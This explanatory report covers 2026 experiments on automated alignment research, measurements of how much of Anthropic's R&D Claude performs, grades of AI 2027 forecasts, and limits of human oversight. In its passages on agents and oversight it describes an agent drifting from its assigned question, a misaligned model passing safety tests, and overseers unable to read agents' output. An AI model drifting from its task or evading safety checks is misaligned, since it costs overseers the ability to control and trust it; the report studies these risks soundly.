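In a study Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let agents propose and test ideas for weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one, as in Aschenbrenner's earlier work at OpenAI. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

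People still helped by giving each copy a vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these hints, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, well short of 0.97. More detailed guidance hurt performance, both when the copies had to follow a fixed workflow and, even more, when Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance. The copies also succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that if taste means only picking directions that end up scoring well, it is debatable whether this problem needs taste or only diversity.

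The agents' methods worked less well in other settings. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, and their second-best made coding worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise, though they tested only one idea at this scale, in a fairly simple way. Still, a researcher with good taste would want to know whether a method was likely to work in other settings, and the agents' score did not reward them for considering this.

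In a larger experiment that August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier work, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip, and the agents could continue for 48 hours. They had to improve the model's scores on several benchmarks at once without making it noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

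The agents reduced all ten behaviours. Their top methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

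Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea once and could not improve it after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the highest of that many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. People who could run their own experiments might have done much better, and the sample might not have included the strongest researchers at the leading developers. The experiment is stronger evidence that agents can search cheaply than that they have better ideas. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while each researcher was paid $150.

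Chen and colleagues also gave 30 groups of agents a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own. The two sets did about equally well. Hints helped a lot in the April study, but human ideas may have mattered less here partly because all 60 groups had read the survey of human research, which already gave them some guidance. On flattery, 98% of the methods built on one published approach, and the agents solved 29.4% of the problem with the survey and 20.7% without it, though each figure comes from a single run.

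Another test more closely resembles plans to have one model align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered only the same ten behaviours, which people had already identified.

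### Agents on open questions

The results were much worse when the agents had no score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished conference submissions and asked the original researchers to grade the agents' papers. One question was how to control a language model's personality traits, and the other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike the data it has been given before. Because neither submission was public, the agents couldn't look up the answers. They had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for experiments.

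The agents, again running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve. But the original researchers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The original researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own, so poor initial ideas were not the main problem. The agents dropped these hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time arguing that no good detector could exist, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, often for the same reasons as the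 human experts, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results, although this agent ran out of money in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews could help train better researchers, since criticising a paper seems easier than writing a good one. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

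Two questions are a very small sample. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so the researchers could not test it properly. The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Several of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Still, the low grades are hard to attribute to bias alone, because the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance either.

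Other AI systems have had papers accepted by conferences or workshops. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them.

Chen and colleagues used the same model, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the task than with the model's general ability, though the tools also differed. An agent that gets a score every half hour can make many bad choices and still succeed, but an agent working on an open question has to judge for itself whether a failed test reflects a bad idea or a bad test. This judgment is the part of taste where the case for people remains strongest. It is unclear how much that protects their jobs, because nobody has measured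 how much of a developer's progress depends on open questions rather than on raising known scores.

### Choosing the problem and controlling the work

In both scored experiments, people decided what the agents should work on and what counted as success. A model could become better than anyone at finding methods without being able to make those decisions well. The decisions depend on which risks seem most serious and what people want AI to do, and a benchmark can't settle either. Chen and colleagues add that when a new kind of failure has no benchmark yet, agents have nothing to optimise until someone notices the failure and finds a way to measure it.

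People may not keep this part of the job permanently. Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that models able to propose their own research directions effectively would remove the only meaningful role people played in the April experiment. A company could also let models choose before they were better at it than people, because waiting for people took too long. OpenAI has said that people still set its priorities, but that is current policy, which the company could change.

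As long as people choose the problems, they can give more chips to safety work, refuse to pursue a dangerous ability or end a project. But an agent may not work on quite the problem they chose. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, people asked for a detector and got a paper claiming that none was possible. The agent reported this change openly, so the reviewers could reject it. Such a change would be harder to spot among hundreds of projects, especially if managers read only model-written summaries.

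The answer may also be wrong without anyone noticing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain critical errors, even if the agents weren't trying to sabotage it. People and agents might both miss the errors, because many of the tasks in this research are vague and hard to supervise. A research director could then choose every problem, keep the power to stop any project, and still approve a safety method that doesn't work.

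## How much research work developers had handed over by late 2026

In the experiments on research taste, people chose the problem and the agents did most of the rest. Developers' records give some idea of how close everyday research had come to that arrangement by late 2026. Models were writing most of the code at leading companies. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI R&D under human supervision, and its models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had until late 2025.

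Most of these measurements come from the companies themselves. They range from a 30% gain to a twelvefold one, largely because they count different things.

### Code

Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Google stated in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code, but Google also makes a lot of software unrelated to AI research.

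The share of Anthropic's code written by AI depends on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put it at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed that claim when it began to circulate in 2025. The later figure of 80% covers only code merged for production. It is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic's records miss some of the lines Claude wrote, and the lines not credited to Claude include code generated automatically by other software.

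The share of lines Claude wrote doesn't measure how much work people saved. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times the 2024 amount. Claude therefore seems to have added a lot of code that the company wouldn't otherwise have produced, as well as writing code that people would have typed themselves. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The amount of code is also growing rapidly far outside AI research. GitHub, where most software projects keep their code, recorded about a billion saved changes in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

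Some of the extra code is useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it didn't speed up the next model by four years.

### Work that Claude leads

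In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI R&D Claude performs, using Epoch AI's automation scale. In August, Claude led 26% of this work under human supervision (level 4 on the scale), up from less than 1% in February.

Mint reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, including the 26% at level 4. Nearly two-thirds was therefore at level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic found no work at level 5, where no person would be involved.

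IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 R&D tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

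Anthropic therefore used its own models to rate its own models. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that this is a risk and that there is no standard method that would let other developers publish comparable numbers. The two copies of Claude could easily share a blind spot. For instance, if a researcher worked out an approach over lunch and then typed a one-line request, the written record might make it look as if Claude had done the thinking. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor measurements like this one.

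The steep rise also needs careful interpretation because the scale has discrete levels. If a large share of tasks was just short of level 4 in February, a moderate improvement in the models could have moved all of them to level 4 by August. The index would then have risen much more than the staff's daily experience changed. The index is better evidence of who directs the work than of how much faster it gets done.

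The index doesn't show whether some parts of research have been handed over faster than others, but Anthropic's compute figures hint that safety research has. In the July week when safety work used about 6% of all compute for AI R&D, it used about 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D. The AI-driven share of safety compute was therefore about twice the share for AI R&D overall. Anthropic cautions that compute is a poor measure of effort on safety, since some of that research relies more on people than on compute.

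In September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than half of the tasks its agents had worked on for four to eight hours and completed successfully had needed human intervention. This figure excludes failures, so the agents must have completed fewer than half of all their attempts at such tasks without help. An intervention might be a short answer to a question or a rescue from a serious mistake, and these have very different implications for how much work developers could hand over.

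Anthropic's figures for individual coding sessions look better. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. A session counted as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A copy of Claude again judged the sessions, and the success rate can change when staff give Claude easier or harder work. In one of Anthropic's examples of an open-ended task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. An agent that can work for two hours without help may well need some over an eight-hour day.

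### Length of tasks

METR's time horizons are a measure that doesn't depend on a developer's own records. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on tasks that take about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 12-hour tasks. Anthropic estimates that the time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier in the series.

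METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours and said this was close to the most it could measure without new tasks. Its existing tasks therefore can't measure how much further the models of late 2026 have come.

The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A researcher who gave it five-hour tasks would have had to find out which half had failed. Failure is easy to spot if a program crashes, but much harder if an experiment finishes and produces a plausible wrong number. By May 2026 the best model's 80% horizon had passed three hours, so a researcher could delegate a morning's work with some confidence.

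Models have improved fastest on work that a computer can score. Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up the training code for a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so no real training run became 52 times faster. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published result from the paper's code and data, models went from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect scores fifteen months later.

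Developers had handed over less of the judgement involved in research. Mythos Preview usually improved on the choices of researchers who had gone off course. But when Anthropic also tested 127 moments at which the researcher had already made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A developer that let the models make every such decision would avoid some of its researchers' poor choices but would also lose many of their best ones.

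### How much faster people work

Early measurements gave little sign of a speedup. In METR's randomised trial with the tools of early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now badly out of date, but the developers' mistake is still a reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. In METR's follow-up, many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were the most likely to decline to take part, so the comparison probably understated the benefit.

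Later studies of software work found large increases in activity. In a study by He and colleagues (2026), 802 developers produced 2.09 times the baseline number of pull requests, which are sets of changes submitted for others to review. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but raised the number of software releases by only 30%. A team can split the same improvement into more pull requests, or write a lot of code that never reaches users.

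Anthropic's staff report much bigger gains. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams, asking how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI model at all, on projects they would have pursued anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. By October, staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

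Few people take these estimates at face value. Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be somewhat below fourfold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey from Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed it. The October figures come from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and METR considered them very weak evidence.

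The LessWrong post *if mythos actually made anthropic employees 4x more* is one of the few attempts at a corrected number. It endorses a guess that Anthropic's staff were working about 1.55 times as fast with AI, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. The person who made the guess had low confidence in it. It is useful mainly because it shows that someone can think the tools are very good and still put the gain far below what users report.

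### How much faster Anthropic's models improve

A progress multiplier would be more informative than any of these estimates, but it is hard to measure because nobody runs the same company without AI for comparison. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. In its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, the company estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

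The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks on it. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

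Their main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

This result depends heavily on unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of public models alone would also fit a single jump, when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the usual rate. The internal scores make that explanation much less plausible. They also explain why the result differs from the speedup of 1.7 in the documentation for another model, Haiku 5.5, which left out the newest internal models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

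The index's weaknesses could bias the estimate in either direction. It measures tasks that are easy to check, on which models have improved most, so it may overstate progress in general. The rate before October 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration. But a backward-looking average could miss a speedup that is still growing as Anthropic automates more of its research.

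METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but is very uncertain about this figure and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assistance, with people still directing the work, and that they saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon become more important. This agrees fairly well with Anthropic's index, in which level 3 is by far the most common. METR saw no strong evidence that a shortage of ideas, chips or data would hold back progress over the next 12 months, but its view of these limits changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

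Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

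METR has some independence from Anthropic. Donations fund it, and it takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI developers give it free access to their models, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains. It also contradicted Anthropic by judging that the company's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial speedup, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation for the result. The assessment covers only one developer, and nobody has published a comparable one of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

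### How the figures fit together

Before new code leads to a better model, someone has to review it, use it in an experiment, wait for the experiment to finish and decide what the result means. Anthropic's staff struggle to keep up with code review and have more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. Gains shrink at each step, so a company could produce eight times as much code while moving about twice as fast.

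Amdahl's law roughly shows how this could happen. Suppose people's labour takes up 55% of a typical project, and waiting for experiments and training takes up the other 45%. If AI makes the labour four times as fast, the whole project goes 1.7 times as fast. If AI makes it 12 times as fast, the project goes only 2.0 times as fast. The staff's estimates of their own productivity could therefore triple between March and October without the company's pace changing very much. The 55% is only an illustration, and the waiting time may also change.

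We can infer almost nothing about the speed of research from the share of work that Claude leads. A person who supervises a level 4 task may save most of a day or may spend the day checking the work. Level 3 tasks also save time, and there are more than twice as many of them, so most of the speedup could come from work that people still direct closely. OpenAI's agents can likewise be valuable even if more than half of their successes on long tasks need help, because a researcher who spends 20 minutes rescuing a six-hour task still saves most of the six hours.

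METR's doubling also differs from the progress multiplier in AI 2027. It covers all improvement in the models, including gains from additional computing power, and its baseline is a period when staff already had some help from AI. If algorithms supply half of progress, as AI 2027 assumes, and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast as before to raise the overall pace to 1.7 times its old level.

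Anthropic's September finding and METR's November estimate overlap, although they appear to conflict. If models improve 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That is less than double, so it is consistent with Anthropic's finding. At the top of METR's range, where progress is three times as fast, the same calculation gives 2.6, and Anthropic's finding would be wrong or out of date. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, is closer to the second view. She wrote that, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

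## How the scenarios' dated predictions have held up

By late 2026, many of the dates in these scenarios had passed. AI 2027 has the most detailed record because it made many numerical predictions and its authors later graded them. They estimated that AI progress in 2025 ran at about two-thirds of the scenario's speed.

### The grading of AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares each prediction for 2025 with what had happened by the end of that year. The team expresses the difference as a pace. If a quantity takes 12 months to reach a value the scenario predicted it would reach in six, its pace is 50%. A pace above 100% means events moved faster than the scenario predicted.

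The overall result was about 65%, but it depends on how the team averaged the 15 predictions, seven of which concern computing power. The team averaged within categories first, so that computing power counted only once, and got between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team prefers the lower result because it is less sure what a given amount of computing power can achieve than how much there will be. That reason is sensible, but with so few predictions, the choice of method can change the result by as much as 26 percentage points.

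One of the worst misses was the forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real faults in open-source software. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Other forecasters also overestimated progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast in a survey of 421 people was 88% for the end of 2025, when the best score was 81%. OpenAI has since said that the benchmark contains flawed tests and that models have seen some of the solutions in training, so it is a poor measure of how much models had improved at coding.

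AI 2027 was more accurate in its financial predictions. It gave OpenBrain annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $18 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The survey's forecasters had expected $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, and the total was $30.4 billion. However, OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than OpenBrain's did in the scenario. Revenue is a useful check because customers pay for what models can do outside a test, but it also grows when a company uses more of its chips to serve customers, which doesn't advance research.

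The prediction of how much AI would speed up an AI developer's own software research scored lowest, with progress at 17% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied that the low score mostly reflects a wrong starting estimate. After AI 2027 was published, a METR trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down, and the AI 2027 team then lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for the start of that year.

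To see why this produces such a low score, suppose the scenario had the speedup rising from 1.2 to 1.4 over the year, and it really rose from 1.0 to 1.2. The growth is the same, but the speedup has only reached the scenario's starting value, so the pace is zero. This is still a real miss, because a developer that gets less help from AI than expected is further from a handover. AI 2027 has the speedup reaching 1.9 by the end of 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic implies that AI had made the company's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast by October, so the gap may have largely closed. However, the two figures measure somewhat different things, and METR's is very uncertain.

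Critics and defenders of AI 2027 can draw opposite conclusions from the same time horizon measurements, because the curve published with the scenario contained an error and rose too steeply. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace of that curve, but at 104% of the pace of a central curve from the model behind the scenario.

Most of AI 2027's descriptions of 2025 were roughly right, including coding agents that took on substantial work and personal assistants that few people used. But the race was closer than expected. The AI 2027 team estimated the lead among the top American developers at zero to two months, compared with three to nine in the scenario.

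In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. Some of the increase may come from the team dropping its oldest predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The biggest remaining miss was public attention to AI, which the team tracks with a single survey. In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forum version of the August post, a team member conceded that the team perhaps should have excluded public attention, since it doesn't affect how fast models improve. Excluding it would raise the estimate further.

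The scenario's account of mid-2026 held up less well. In the story, China merges its AI projects into one, which had apparently not happened. OpenBrain has also protected itself against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by then, whereas the team judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet secure against their own agents.

### From a pace to a date

AI 2027 places the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence between the beginning and end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team also expects growth in training compute and research staff to slow. With that slowdown included, its model gives a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Without it, full automation of coding would arrive in mid-2027 at the 75% pace from August, and in early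 2028 at 60%.

Stretching the whole scenario by one factor can mislead, because the pace in 2025 mostly reflects growth from people and chips. The speed of the takeoff depends on how much AI systems speed up their own improvement, and the 2025 data contain little information about that. At 65% of the scenario's pace, a one-year takeoff would take about 18 months, but the feedback from AI systems improving themselves could just as well be strong enough for a takeoff that starts late and still takes a year, or too weak for any takeoff. In February, Kokotajlo's median for the length of the takeoff was about one year and Lifland's was about two.

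Later dates would also change other parts of the story. Governments would have more time to react, and different companies might be in the lead. In the discussion of *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, a member of the AI 2027 team said that a scenario with longer timelines would be a new set of best guesses rather than the original plot stretched out.

### How the authors changed their forecasts

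Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By the end of 2025 both men had moved their forecasts later. They now forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. It is reached when a developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In January 2026 newspapers reported the later forecasts as a retreat, one under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

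Three months later, both had moved their forecasts most of the way back. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a median of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. Time horizons had kept growing fast with new models, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. His date therefore moved because of both the new data and a changed judgement about what the milestone requires.

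In August the team moved its dates slightly earlier again and added a method that extrapolates coding uplift. Kokotajlo assumes that the current uplift is 2, meaning AI makes coding twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of around May 2028. Starting instead from the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly the lowest plausible value, would push it back to spring 2030.

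One reader objected that a speedup, however large, doesn't show that the AI can work without human coders. If people are still essential for a small part of the job, a company can't lay them off. The method relies on the assumption that nobody could reach an uplift of 20 while such a part remained.

The team got similar dates from extrapolating time horizons, uplift and revenue, which made Kokotajlo a little more confident. The same people chose the inputs for all three methods, which weakens the agreement as evidence. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views. Their forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so a delay caused by regulation or a voluntary pause wouldn't count against the forecasts.

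### The other scenarios

Kokotajlo's older story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, has held up very well for something written in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists its main errors. The story predicted that America would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that an AI would beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. Scott Alexander, who wrote this assessment, also worked on AI 2027, but the dates are easy to check. The record is good evidence that Kokotajlo can extend trends in AI, although the story ends before a handover begins.

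The date in Gabriel Mukobi's story was wrong, as he had expected. In the story, DeepMind automates nearly all of its research before February 2025, when Anthropic actually released its coding agent.

*Situational Awareness* has predicted what goes into AI better than who controls it. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum post whose author drafted it with help from Claude, grades eight of Aschenbrenner's claims. It rates three as on track: the growth of effective compute, the rise in investment, and models that outperform college graduates at knowledge work. It rates his expectation that openly available models would fade as wrong. By mid-2026, models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were only about three to six months behind the best closed ones. This weakens his case for the Project, since guarding a company's secrets may gain America months instead of years.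 One reader thought the gap was still large enough to matter in a race. AGI by 2027 and a government project by 2027 or 2028 remain open, and it is too early to grade the intelligence explosion.

Bolder predictions have mostly failed. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor (2025) checked a sample that included predictions that AGI would arrive by the end of 2025 and, from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code within six months. She judged both false, the second "in the relevant sense", since lines of code are a poor measure. She also notes that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect the most from AI, so their failures are weak evidence about more careful forecasts.

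### Anthropic's date and Greenblatt's critique

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 by its researcher Ryan Greenblatt, made this prediction testable. Greenblatt defined powerful AI as a system that could do essentially all AI R&D without people, at least as fast as people would have done it, and the vast majority of remote office work. He put the chance of such a system by early 2027 at about 6%.

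He argued mainly that existing trends were far too slow. He also expected a long tail of skills that are hard to automate, and perhaps one to four years between automating engineering and powerful AI. Even if AI made engineers ten times as fast, he thought overall progress might be only about 70% faster.

Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt worked out what 2026 would have to look like if it was right. He took AI 2027's timetable and compressed it to about 60% of its length:

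| Date | Speedup of research engineers | What AI can do at the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 | Usually completes engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 | Usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Much higher | Does essentially all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Much higher | Does essentially all AI R&D |

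Greenblatt was too cautious in expecting December 2026 to look like the row for March. He had calculated that METR's trend would reach 16 hours at a 50% success rate, and three hours at 80%, by the end of 2026, but METR reported both for Mythos Preview in May. He halves METR's 50% figure to estimate performance on a company's internal work, which gives at least eight hours, or a full working day. Other forecasters were also too cautious. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a time-horizon prediction from mid-January already looked too conservative in early March.

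The later rows fit the evidence much less well. Anthropic's staff reported speedups well above 5x by October, though only in informal polls. In August, people still closely directed nearly two-thirds of the company's AI R&D, which is hard to reconcile with agents that usually finish months of engineering on their own.

Greenblatt has since raised his estimate of the chance of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little below 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He would count Anthropic's prediction as clearly wrong if AI is obviously incapable of all the work in his definition by July 2027. A miss would not prove that the forecast was unreasonable, because the company's wording varied between "expect" and "could", and he had to guess that it meant a chance of about 50%.

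### Predictions about the handover itself

Almost all the predictions graded so far concern the period before a handover. People with very different views of the handover can agree about that period. In the survey of 421 forecasters, those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. Second Thoughts argues that the explosive and more gradual views give nearly the same predictions until AI is close to matching people in general. Lifland thinks useful evidence will appear earlier, but that people will have to look for it deliberately and interpret it carefully.

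AI 2027 makes a few more numerical predictions for the end of 2026. It predicts that the leading company will be worth about $2.5 trillion. The 80% time horizon will be about three working weeks according to the scenario's original model, or about a year according to a version of the newer one. METR's current tasks can't measure horizons anywhere near that long, so the time horizon prediction may become untestable.

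The main claims about the handover are that the progress multiplier rises from 4 to 50 within six months, that models acquire research taste soon after they can do all the coding, and that a misaligned model passes its safety tests. Repeated outside assessments like METR's could test the multiplier claim as the rise happens. The claim about safety tests is much harder to check, since a model that passes them might be safe. The AI Futures Project doubts that anyone will be able to say with high confidence, even at the end of 2026, whether a takeoff will begin in 2027.

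## How long people can follow and check research done by AI

As a developer hands over more of its research to AI, its staff spend less time doing research and more time overseeing it. The parts of meaningful oversight weaken for different reasons. The volume and speed of the research mainly make it harder to follow. Staff are less able to notice misconduct when they lack the skill to check the work, can't read the models' reasoning, or have got used to trusting the models' work. They may still have the power to stop the research after they can no longer follow it or notice misconduct, but that power is of little use if they don't know when to stop it.

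### More than anyone can read

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much text automated researchers would produce. If 10,000 agents each wrote 1,000 tokens a second, they would produce nearly a trillion (10¹²) tokens a day. A staff of 1,000 doing nothing but reading, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, would get through nearly 100 million (10⁸) words a day. The agents would therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the staff could read. If the number of agents grew as fast as the world's AI computing power, the ratio would reach about a million by September 2030.

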